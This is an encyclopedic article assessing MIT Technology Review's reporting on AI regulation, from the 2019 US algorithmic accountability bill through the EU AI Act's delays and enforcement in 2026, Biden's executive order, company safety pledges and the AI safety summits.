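# MIT Technology Review's coverage of AI regulation and policy

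## The magazine, its reporters and its early coverage of AI law

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owns MIT Technology Review, a magazine about new technology. It began in 1899 as The Technology Review, a publication of the university's alumni association. A 1998 relaunch dropped "The" from the name and aimed the magazine at general readers rather than alumni. It now comes out in print every two months and online daily, and artificial intelligence is one of its main subjects. Its reporters have covered attempts to regulate AI since at least 2019, at first mostly in Washington and later in Brussels, London and the American states.

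The publisher, Technology Review, Inc., is a nonprofit company wholly owned by MIT. Paula Hammond, an MIT professor, co-chairs its board, and MIT's laboratories produce some of the research that the magazine's reporters cite when they write about AI. A notice in the January/February 2026 issue, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), states that the views in its pages are "not always shared by the Institute". In an older description of its work, the magazine made a stronger promise: "our coverage is independent of any influence, including our ownership by MIT". This is a statement of policy, which outsiders can test only by examining individual articles.

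Media Bias/Fact Check's *MIT Technology Review*, a profile on a site that rates news outlets, lists advertising and subscriptions as the magazine's sources of revenue. The staff list in the 2026 issue suggests there are others, since it includes departments for events, licensing and sponsored content, and a development manager. The issue opens with a two-page advertisement for EmTech AI, the magazine's own conference for business leaders, and a few pages later the consultancy Infosys advertises its AI services. Companies that sell AI therefore help pay for a magazine that reports on the rules for AI. Most technology publications have the same arrangement, and the usual safeguard is to separate sales staff from writers, as the magazine's staff list does.

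MIT Technology Review (2021) announced in July of that year that Mat Honan was joining from BuzzFeed News as editor in chief. He still held the post in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Introduces New Print Editor, Previews "Impossible Ideas" Issue* (2026). The magazine's new print editor had joined that spring.

### What counts as the magazine's view

Some of the magazine's articles carry more weight than others. Its main format is the news report, for which a staff writer gathers documents and interviews and an editor reviews the result. The same newsroom also produces explainers, which start from a question. These run in print under the heading "TR Explains" and often appear online as numbered lists of things to know about a new law.

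The newsletters are less formal than the articles. The Algorithm covers AI weekly, and The Technocrat, now discontinued, did the same for technology policy. Their writers use the first person, guess at what will happen next and give their opinions. Honan also has a newsletter, The Debrief, and Honan's sign-up page for it, *The real story behind the biggest news in tech*, offers subscribers "our editor in chief's perspective". Newsletter items often reappear on the website as ordinary articles, with only a note at the end to identify their source, and the 2026 print issue runs The Algorithm as a column. The Download, a daily roundup, mixes the magazine's own stories with links to other outlets' work, so a second-hand summary of it can easily credit the magazine with someone else's reporting.

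Outside contributors, often academics or campaigners, write opinion pieces. MIT Technology Review Insights, a commercial arm, produces custom content, the trade's term for articles and reports that a company pays for. Insights has its own editors, who are listed separately from the newsroom on the staff list. An Insights page may describe a law accurately, but it was paid for by someone with an interest in the subject.

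The best places to find the magazine's judgement on an AI law are its news reports and explainers, because the newsroom as a whole vouches for them. Any verdict quoted in them belongs to the person quoted. A verdict in a newsletter is the reporter's own and not a house position, though readers can learn something about the magazine from it, since the magazine hired the reporter and printed the piece. An opinion piece gives only its author's view, and sponsored work should not count at all. The nearest things to a collective opinion are the yearly list of ten breakthrough technologies, which Honan introduces with the words "we believe", and the AI Hype Index, which its makers describe as "highly subjective", but neither is mainly about legislation.

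### The reporters

Much of the judgement is personal, so it matters who was writing. Karen Hao joined the magazine in 2018 from the news site Quartz. She had earlier worked as an engineer at a startup that grew out of Google's research arm. Her author page, MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*, lists her beat as the ethics and social impact of AI. She wrote The Algorithm until she left for The Wall Street Journal in 2022.

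Melissa Heikkilä joined the magazine in May of that year. She had covered AI policy for Politico in London and Brussels, according to her Slush conference biography, *Melissa Heikkilä*, and had earlier worked at The Economist and the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat. She had therefore seen European Union lawmaking up close before she began explaining the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, to the magazine's mostly American readers. She left to become AI correspondent of the Financial Times, starting on 27 January 2025, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkila as AI correspondent*. Late that year the two publications began a joint newsletter, The State of AI, and MIT Technology Review announced an edition on privacy that paired her with her former colleague Eileen Guo.

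Tate Ryan-Mosley started at the magazine as a researcher on special newsroom projects and became a data and audio reporter, focusing on "the social and political impact of new technologies", according to MIT Technology Review's page *Tate Ryan-Mosley*. Ryan-Mosley went on to cover technology policy in The Technocrat. By January 2026 Ryan-Mosley, like Heikkilä, was no longer on the staff list.

Three other writers covered the subject into 2026, and all of them wrote about the dispute between the federal government and the states over who may regulate AI. James O'Donnell, much of whose work concerns AI in policing, war and surveillance, was senior reporter for AI and hardware in January 2026 and, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tracks AI Agent Liability, Data Center Backlash* (2026), senior AI reporter in September. Grace Huckins, who uses they/them pronouns, began a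 doctorate in neuroscience and philosophy in 2018, according to Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* (2025). In June 2025 they were still a Stanford lecturer and freelance science writer, according to Hamilton's *Explaining the Brain* (2025). By January 2026 they were on the magazine's staff as an AI reporter, and it was still publishing their work that November. Michelle Kim was listed in January 2026 as an editorial fellow, a junior post.

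### Statutes, orders and promises

That contest, and most of the coverage before it, turns on a few legal distinctions. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. At the federal level both houses of Congress must approve it and the president must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. A statute can impose duties on private companies and set penalties for breaking them, and it stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can tell an agency how to use powers that it already has, but it cannot by itself give the agency new power over a company, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Tech Policy Press' *Congress should pass AI law to reassure the public*, an opinion piece, rests part of its case on exactly this weakness: orders are "easily rescindable at any time".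 A voluntary commitment is weaker still. A company promises to do something, and if it stops, no regulator can fine it merely for stopping. (A company that advertises a promise and secretly breaks it may be guilty of deception under consumer law, but that is a roundabout sort of enforcement.)

The other distinction is between federal and state power. The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including the power to regulate commerce between states, which covers nearly all software. The states keep a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, and they have used it to regulate AI. Illinois, for instance, has had a law on AI analysis of video job interviews since 2020. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating in a whole field. Lawyers call both kinds of displacement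 preemption. Until Congress passes a broad law on AI, there is little federal law to override state rules, and a president who dislikes those rules has to persuade Congress or look for a less direct method. By March 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy group that opposes preemption, was describing the Trump administration's preemption efforts as "failed".

### Congress in 2019

None of this was in active dispute when Hao began covering the subject. MIT Technology Review's *Congress wants to protect you from biased algorithms* (2019) appeared on 15 April, first in The Algorithm and then as an article. Five days earlier, three Democrats had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Hao described as one of the country's first major efforts to regulate AI.

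The bill would have required big companies to audit their machine-learning systems for bias and discrimination and promptly correct any problems they found. They would also have had to check for privacy and security risks in any process that used sensitive personal data, whether or not it involved machine learning. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, would have enforced the rules. Hao tied the proposal to recent cases: a hiring tool at Amazon that penalized women, commercial face-analysis products that did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and a Facebook system that probably steered housing and job advertisements in a discriminatory way. The article doesn't mention that the best-known research on the face-analysis problem came from MIT's Media Lab. The omission doesn't weaken the argument, since the finding has held up well, but it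 might matter to readers judging the magazine's independence.

Hao acknowledged the bill's limits. Its sponsors all came from one party, while the other held the Senate and the White House. Few members of Congress understood the technology well enough to write careful rules for it. Mutale Nkonde, a researcher at the Data & Society institute who had taken part in the discussions behind the bill, put the number at "three or four". Probably the most durable point in the piece is that American regulation is divided by industry, with one agency for cars and another for household appliances, whereas a technology such as face recognition is used in policing, driving and shops. A single rule would fit some of these uses badly, while separate rules would leave gaps.

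Hao's sourcing is narrower than it looks. Besides Nkonde, Hao quoted the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, also of Data & Society, who called the bill a "great first step", and Bendert Zevenbergen, a Princeton researcher who had advised in the European Parliament. Hao quoted no companies or opponents of the bill, and didn't define "big". The bill's text set the threshold at average yearly receipts above $50 million or data on more than a million people or devices. Hao also didn't mention that the bill let companies decide whether to publish their audits, which matters a great deal for a law about accountability.

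Hao thought the bill was unlikely to pass, and it died with that Congress. Its sponsors tried again in 2022 and 2023 without success. Nkonde expected a bill on deepfakes soon, and one was introduced within a couple of months. Nkonde also predicted a new agency for advanced technology and a time when regulating the industry would be "a no-brainer", but neither had come by the end of 2022. Zevenbergen placed Europe in the "second tier" of AI development, behind the United States and China, and Hao saw America's lead as a unique opportunity to shape AI's effects worldwide. However, Europe was the first of the three to pass a comprehensive law.

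### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

With Congress stuck, the next substantial American measure came from the White House. On 4 October 2022, after about a year of consultation, its Office of Science and Technology Policy published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective; they should not discriminate; they should protect people's data and leave them some control over it; people should know when such a system is in use and how it affects them; and they should be able, where appropriate, to opt out and deal with a human.

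Heikkilä covered it the same day, in "The White House just unveiled a new AI Bill of Rights". She called it "the first big step to hold AI to account", according to Mind Matters' *Does the White House AI Bill of Rights Amount To Anything?* (2022), a survey of the press reaction. The White House used similar language in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), which said it was "time to hold big technology companies accountable". Heikkilä's experts also praised the document. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, found it "impressive" and a very good starting point, but added that it did not end the discussion. Willmary Escoto of the digital rights group Access Now liked that it stressed collecting as little data as possible and named harms from technologies such as emotion recognition.

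The Blueprint was a white paper, which ranks below even an executive order, and nobody was obliged to follow it. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) reported that the principles lacked the force of law and that officials expected enforcement sector by sector, with the health department, for example, looking at AI in medicine and the housing department at discrimination in housing prices. Agencies would have used powers they already had, so the plan ran into the division by industry that Hao had described three years before. Jennifer Conrad, in Wired, judged the document toothless against large technology companies but allowed that it might influence what government agencies buy. The policy researcher Alex Engler told VentureBeat that it contained almost nothing from law enforcement, arguably the place where a bill of rights would matter most.

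Mind Matters presented Heikkilä's verdict as the hopeful view and Wired's as the jaundiced one, but that contrast is probably too neat. A short IT World Canada summary that named a Technology Review article among its sources notes both the absence of concrete enforcement and critics' complaint that the plan "lacks teeth". Heikkilä's readers therefore very likely met the objection too, under a more generous headline. Whether the headline was too generous depends on what counts as a "step". The Blueprint did go further than any earlier White House statement of aims, and it gave agencies and campaigners a common list to argue from. But it did less to hold companies to account than the failed bill of 2019 would have done, since that bill would at least have had a regulator enforce its demands.

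## The EU AI Act, from draft to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act as a binding law in April 2021, a year and a half before the White House published its Blueprint in October 2022. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, then took three years to agree on a single text. Melissa Heikkilä and Tate Ryan-Mosley explained the law to the magazine's readers while it was still changing, which accounts for some of their mistakes but not the worst one.

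### What the Act requires

The Act is modeled on product safety law, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. (Selbst is the legal scholar Hao quoted in 2019.) Companies that make lifts or toys must show that their products meet requirements before selling them, and officials can later order dangerous products off the market. The Act treats AI systems in much the same way, with requirements that increase with the risk of the use.

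The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI altogether. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, lists nine, including social scoring, scraping face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The list also includes live face recognition by police in public places, but the Act makes exceptions for serious crimes such as terrorism.

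High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to manage the risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, describes two ways into this category. A system may be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or it may serve a sensitive purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. The difference matters mainly because the two groups have different deadlines.

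Transparency duties apply more widely. Companies must label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and makers of generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect it. Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry few or no duties.

After the Commission's proposal, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Developers must document how they built a model, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

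The Act also binds companies outside Europe if their systems, or the output of those systems, reach the EU market. It does not cover military and national security uses, scientific research or private use, according to *The Finalized EU AI Act*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank.

### Explaining a moving draft

The magazine's first guide to the law appeared on 13 May 2022, the month Heikkilä joined. *A quick guide to the most important AI law* (Heikkilä, 2022) called the draft "the mother of all AI laws" and began with the harms it was meant to curb: wrongful arrests, wrong grades and financial ruin. It correctly explained that high-risk uses would face "extra checks" and that only "unacceptable" ones would be banned. Face recognition was the main political fight. Germany and some members of Parliament wanted to ban its use in public places by both police and private companies.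 San Francisco and Virginia had local restrictions, but a European ban would cover 27 countries and more than 447 million people (MIT Technology Review, 2022). Heikkilä viewed the Act favourably, writing that it could set a global standard if the EU passed it in a strong form.

That October, Heikkilä's *The EU wants to put companies on the hook for harmful AI* covered a companion bill, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from an AI system. For example, a job applicant who could show that a résumé-screening program had discriminated against them could ask a court to make the company hand over information about the program, then use it to claim damages. Heikkilä thought the directive would "add teeth" to the AI Act.

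This news report included a wider range of views than the guide. Technology companies warned of a "chilling" effect on innovation, while consumer groups thought the bill too weak. Heikkilä also spoke to Thomas Boué of BSA, a software lobby whose members include Microsoft and IBM. Boué said one advantage of the bill was that victims would have a common way to seek compensation across the EU.

Heikkilä expected the directive to become law in a couple of years, at about the same time as the Act, but warned that it faced amendment and intense lobbying. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* reports that the Commission later withdrew it. The EU has separately extended its product liability rules to software, but those deal with injury and with damage to property or data, so they wouldn't help the job applicant in Heikkilä's example.

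Ryan-Mosley's "Five big takeaways from Europe's AI Act" followed in June 2023, after Parliament had voted on its own version. The takeaways were a ban on emotion recognition by police, schools and employers; a ban on live biometric identification in public and on predictive policing; a ban on social scoring; new limits on generative AI; and tighter rules for the algorithms that recommend posts on social media. The article quoted two politicians, Parliament's president Roberta Metsola and the Commission's Margrethe Vestager, who both supported the law. But Ryan-Mosley explained that Parliament's version was a negotiating position, that the three institutions' drafts differed a lot, and that police groups opposed the biometric ban.

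The warning was needed, because only the ban on social scoring survived largely intact. The ban on emotion recognition no longer covered police, the biometric ban gained exceptions, and social media recommendations were no longer classed as high-risk.

One of the five points was wrong even as an account of the draft. Ryan-Mosley wrote that the draft would ban copyrighted material from the training data of large language models, but it would have required developers only to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used. A month earlier, in *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason had correctly listed "detailed summaries" of such data among the draft's requirements. The difference matters to publishers and AI companies because a ban would have made most existing language models illegal in Europe.

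### The deal of December 2023

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Heikkilä's *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act* is probably MIT Technology Review's best article on the law. She called the Act "a major deal" because it brought rules and enforcement to an industry she described as a "Wild West". She argued for binding rules because companies can drop their ethics policies whenever they like, and responsible AI teams are often among the first to be laid off. She thought the new duties on chatbots and deepfakes went a step beyond what AI companies had promised the White House that year.

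The rest of the explainer was more sceptical. Under a heading about AI companies still having "a lot of wiggle room", Heikkilä pointed out that the strictest rules would depend on the computing power used in training, a figure that often only the developer knows. A Commission official would not confirm to her that the threshold covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Her point about self-reporting still holds, since developers must notify the Commission themselves, but today's leading models are all above the threshold. She also argued bluntly that national security concerns had prevailed in the debate over police use of biometrics.

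The explainer's timetable was correct. The bans would apply six months after the law entered into force, the rules for general-purpose models after a year, and most of the rest after two years. Heikkilä also described high-risk systems as strictly regulated, not banned.

### The March 2024 article as a test of accuracy

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024. *The AI Act is done. Here's what will (and won't) change* (2024), again by Heikkilä, came out within a week. Heikkilä had followed the law since obtaining an early draft in 2021, and this piece was more personal. It contains the most serious error in MIT Technology Review's coverage of the Act.

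Heikkilä wrote that the law restricts uses with a high risk to fundamental rights, in areas such as healthcare, education and policing, and that these uses would be outlawed by the end of the year. She then wrote that the Act also bans "unacceptable" uses. A hospital manager reading this would have concluded that diagnostic software, which the Act permits but regulates, was about to become illegal in Europe.

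This was almost certainly a slip rather than a misunderstanding. Heikkilä drew the distinction correctly in 2022 and in December 2023, and later in the same article she listed the duties that makers of high-risk systems would have to meet, which would make no sense if the systems were illegal. Still, the mistake appears under the first of the article's numbered points, where a hurried reader is most likely to see it. It was also avoidable, since Meyer (2024) correctly described high-risk systems as legal under conditions in a Fortune newsletter that same week.

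The dates were a mixture:

- Heikkilä treated Parliament's vote as the last formality. The Council still had to approve the Act, and did so on 21 May 2024, as the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes.
- She expected the law to enter into force in May. It did so on 1 August, after publication in July.
- She expected the bans before the end of 2024. They began on 2 February 2025. The six-month interval was right, so this error follows from the one before.
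- She wrote that makers of high-risk systems would have new obligations when the Act applied in full, in three years. That was correct for AI in regulated products, but the deadline for the listed uses, such as hiring and policing, was only two years away. Lawmakers have since postponed it to December 2027, so her date is now closer to the truth than it was when she wrote it.

The forecast date slipped by a few months, which did readers little harm. She accurately described the duties on general-purpose models.

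Her judgements have held up better than the dates she gave. She welcomed the labelling of AI-generated content but doubted it would work, because watermarks were experimental and easy to tamper with. The marking duty has applied to new systems since August 2026, and lawmakers gave the makers of older systems until 2 December. The Commission did not publish its guidelines on marking until 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. This suggests she was right to expect difficulty, though it does not prove that watermarks fail.

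She also praised the right to complain about an AI system and to get an explanation of its decisions, calling it an important first step. But she worried that few people know enough about algorithms to realize that one has harmed them. The Act does little about this, since its duty to promote "AI literacy" mainly concerns the staff of companies that make or use AI, and lawmakers weakened that duty in 2026. She didn't foresee another obstacle. People send their complaints to a national authority, and several countries had still not appointed theirs in summer 2026, a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The right to an explanation covers only decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, so it probably won't be much use until the rules for those systems apply.

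### Rights groups and small firms

Heikkilä gave the human rights objection one sentence in March 2024, reporting that Access Now considered the Act a failure because it did not ban practices such as face recognition outright. The group's complaint was broader. Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'* quoted its analyst Daniel Leufer calling the law "a victory for industry and police", and also carried criticism of the exemptions for migration authorities. In Popular Science's *EU's powerful AI Act is here. But is it too late?*, Leufer had objected to the whole approach of sorting uses by risk, which he saw as a concession to industry and police. MIT Technology Review's readers would not have learned that some campaigners rejected the Act's design as well as its exceptions.

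The coverage gave less space to industry's objections. In December 2023 Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, then head of the lobby DigitalEurope, complained that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. She worried especially about small software firms with no experience of product safety law. Heikkilä's explainer that month mentioned a debate over "whether regulation would kill innovation", and her March article did not mention the burden on small firms. Of these pieces, only her 2022 liability report presented both sides.

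That imbalance matters because the EU later changed the law in response to the industry's objection. In 2026 it let companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in yearly turnover use simplified paperwork previously reserved for smaller ones. Access Now's side could point to one new ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

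### Delay and enforcement, 2025 and 2026

Heikkilä had left the magazine by the time the Act's first bans took effect. The magazine does not seem to have published another explainer on the Act in 2025 or 2026, and by then its reporters on AI law were writing mostly about the United States. Its readers had a good account of how the law came about but little help understanding what happened afterward.

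The EU then retreated on high-risk systems. Companies were supposed to comply with the Act by following technical standards, which turn a phrase like "suitable data" into something an engineer can check. The two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Meanwhile, businesses complained of overlapping rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. The main high-risk rules would have begun six days later.

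The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for the original dates, the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Rules | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | In force; literacy duty weaker |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | In force; models released before that date have until August 2027 |
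| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | In force; older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems: listed uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems: parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

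Critics thought Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo made the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only bought time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The dates support her on the second point, since the core duties remain and will take effect later.

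Enforcement against the developers of the most advanced models did start on time. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission nevertheless describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", and said before the powers took effect that nothing would change in one important way. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff that July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

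## The US, the UK and other governments, 2023 and 2024

On 21 June 2023, while Europe was still negotiating the AI Act, the US Senate leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, presented his SAFE Innovation Framework for AI legislation. SAFE stood for security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability, meaning that people should be able to find out why a system gave the answer it did. The framework did not include a bill. Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow, so he planned invitation-only "insight forums" where senators would learn from executives, researchers and campaigners before committees wrote the laws.

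In July, Ryan-Mosley's *Three things to know about how the US Congress might regulate AI* picked out three themes from the plan and the bills that preceded it. The first was protecting innovation, which Schumer had called the "north star" of his approach. Ryan-Mosley took this to mean that lawmakers would ask technology executives how they wanted to be regulated. The second was that AI should reflect democratic values, a phrase that had much to do with competition with China. The third was Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. It was unclear whether the law would also protect a company whose own chatbot had written the offending text.

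Ryan-Mosley's first theme proved the most useful guide. In a January 2024 column that also ran as Government Technology's *Four Lessons from 2023 Point to Future of AI* (2024), she noted that the guest list for the forums "skewed heavily toward industry". By October 2023, congressional committees had held nearly three dozen hearings on AI that year, and members had introduced more than 30 bills, according to *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a survey by the law firm Covington. But the forums led only to a "roadmap", which Schumer and three colleagues released in May 2024, a week before EU ministers gave the AI Act their final approval, as Semafor noted. In it, they called for billions of dollars in research funding and left the drafting of any rules to the committees. Congress had not settled the Section 230 question by the end of 2024. In 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, quoted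 in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, said there was still "no federal law on the books" governing how companies build and test the most powerful systems.

### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, which Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä explained in *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*. Williams (2023), introducing their article in The Download, called the order the "most sweeping set of AI rules and guidelines yet" in the United States. She said it would bring more transparency about how companies' models work, and new standards, especially for labeling AI-generated content.

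Much of this was less demanding than it sounds. The order told the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarks and on proving where content came from, but it did not require companies to label anything. According to the White House fact sheet, which The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) annotated, federal agencies would use those tools in their own communications and "set an example for the private sector". A blogger who read the whole order concluded, in *On the Executive Order*, that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all from within the government.

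The main exception was a duty on the developers of very large models to give the government their safety test results. It applied, whatever the tests showed, to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the AI Act, or a lower amount for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä found the duty surprising because Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that presidents normally use in national emergencies. They were right to single it out, but they wrongly wrote that developers would have to share results if the tests showed a possible risk to national security. The error matters because, under that version, a company could have avoided reporting any model that it had itself judged safe.

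The explainer covered the order's weaknesses much better. It pointed out that the order included little on enforcement, that a future president could overturn it at any time, and that it lacked the legitimacy of a law passed by Congress. Such a law looked unlikely, as Anu Bradford, a Columbia University law professor, told the magazine that Congress was "deeply polarized and even dysfunctional". Experts also disagreed about whether the order did enough to protect people from harms that AI was already causing.

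Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The explainer had mentioned this possibility. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reporting of test results routine, but had not finished it. By the end of that year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Trump had issued his own order directing federal agencies to act against "onerous and excessive" state rules.

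### The companies' promises

Biden's order built on eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The explainer wrongly dated them to August and used the contradictory phrase "voluntary requirements". The companies agreed to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

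A year later Heikkilä asked the companies what they had done about each promise, and all but Inflection replied. Her report was most favorable about the first and fifth commitments. The companies said they now had both staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming, and several had built watermarking tools or joined a shared standard for recording an image's origin. Four of them had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for exchanging safety information, in line with the second commitment. For the third and fourth, the companies described security measures and "bug bounties", which pay outsiders who find flaws. For the remaining three, they cited published model reports, research on bias and scientific projects. Heikkilä concluded that testing and watermarking had improved but that there was still no meaningful transparency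 or accountability.

Asking the companies was a reasonable way to start, and going through the list one promise at a time made vague answers easy to spot. But the companies were describing their own conduct, and an outsider could verify only some of it. Another anniversary check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, and called adherence "patchy". The two verdicts are compatible, but readers can't tell from either how much difference the promises made, since companies with valuable models had reasons to test and guard them anyway.

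That September, Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that nobody knows what "state-of-the-art" watermarking means, and that a company promising it gets to decide. He added that only the largest firms could make such commitments.

### 120 bills and no law

Jernite was speaking to MIT Technology Review for an article about Congress, which Government Technology reprinted as *More Than 120 AI Bills Currently Processing in Congress*. To see what lawmakers cared about, MIT Technology Review went through a list of AI bills kept by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. One bill would have stopped AI from launching a nuclear weapon on its own, and another would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. The magazine warned that most of the bills would never become law.

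Democrats had sponsored two-thirds of the bills. Congress classified 28% as science, technology and communications, 22% as commerce, 18% as the workings of government and 9% as national security. Labor accounted for 2%, and civil rights and the environment for 1% each. These figures probably understate the interest in discrimination, because Congress gives each bill one main policy area, and a bill about biased lending software could count as commerce. The interviews are better evidence of how lawmakers treated the issue. The Republican-led House science committee was passing AI bills, but its spokeswoman, Heather Vaughan, said that none of them dealt with bias, which she called "one of the more ideological issues". The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, told the magazine that she found this "surprising and disappointing". In the Senate, Ted Cruz had added an amendment forbidding action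 to ensure "inclusivity and equity" in the design of AI. By contrast, the whole purpose of the 2019 bill that Hao covered was to address bias.

Most of the bills that were advancing were modest. A Senate committee had approved five in July, and the House science committee had approved nine on 11 September, on subjects such as AI education, computing resources for researchers and technical guidelines. Many explicitly made the guidelines voluntary. Vaughan explained that "Republicans don't go in for mandates for the most part." She also cited concerns about stifling innovation, but when the magazine asked who had raised them, the answer was unnamed "third parties". David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, suggested that because chief executives had publicly asked for regulation, their lobbyists could hardly try to kill every bill and instead worked to make "compliance optional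 and enforcement impossible".

This is a stronger piece of reporting than the 2019 article because it gives the Republican case in a Republican official's own words and then tests it. It presents deepfakes as the one issue on which the parties were likely to cooperate. It names the Defiance Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but omits that the Senate had already passed it in July. The House did not take it up, and nearly all of the 120 bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The article was still right about cooperation on deepfakes. One of the five bills from the Senate committee made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and the next Congress passed it as the Take It Down Act in April 2025. Trump signed it the following month.

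A few months before the count, Ryan-Mosley, Heikkilä and their colleague Zeyi Yang had been more hopeful. In an outlook for 2024 that the Boston Global Forum (2024) reprinted, they expected the United States to grade uses of AI by risk, somewhat as the AI Act does. The White House budget office issued rules of that kind in March 2024, but only for the federal government's own use of AI. Their description of the "US flavor" of policy as friendly to industry, focused on best practices and different for each sector has proved more accurate.

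### The summits, and which risks to worry about

The same outlook had one sentence on British policy, which said that the UK did not intend to regulate AI in the short term. This was correct, and Britain passed no general AI law in 2024. It had chosen to lead instead by hosting the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration (CSET, 2023). It focused on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the newsletter of the campaign group Connected by Data, the signatories set an agenda of "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and building national policies based on those risks. They also committed to supporting an international network of research on frontier safety. These commitments were not legally binding.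 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced separately that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the details "light".

MIT Technology Review gave the summit little coverage. It seems to have published no full report, and none of the ten outside stories that The Download recommended the day before the summit opened was about it. In her January column, Ryan-Mosley mentioned the summit only to observe that Biden had timed his order to come out a few days earlier so that America would look like a leader in regulation. The magazine also seems not to have covered the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits they had set. Semafor read the much smaller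 attendance there as a sign of fading interest in safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that the hosts had added "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda. The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved further from Bletchley's concerns, and the United States and Britain both refused to sign its declaration.

The gap matters because governments argued most openly at the summits about which dangers deserved attention. Context, a news site, reported that rights groups and unions held events around Britain that week to protest that predictions of doom were drawing attention away from the harms of existing systems. But according to Fortune (2023), several Chinese academics at Bletchley had signed a statement asking for stricter measures than the declaration or Biden's order, because they feared for humanity's survival.

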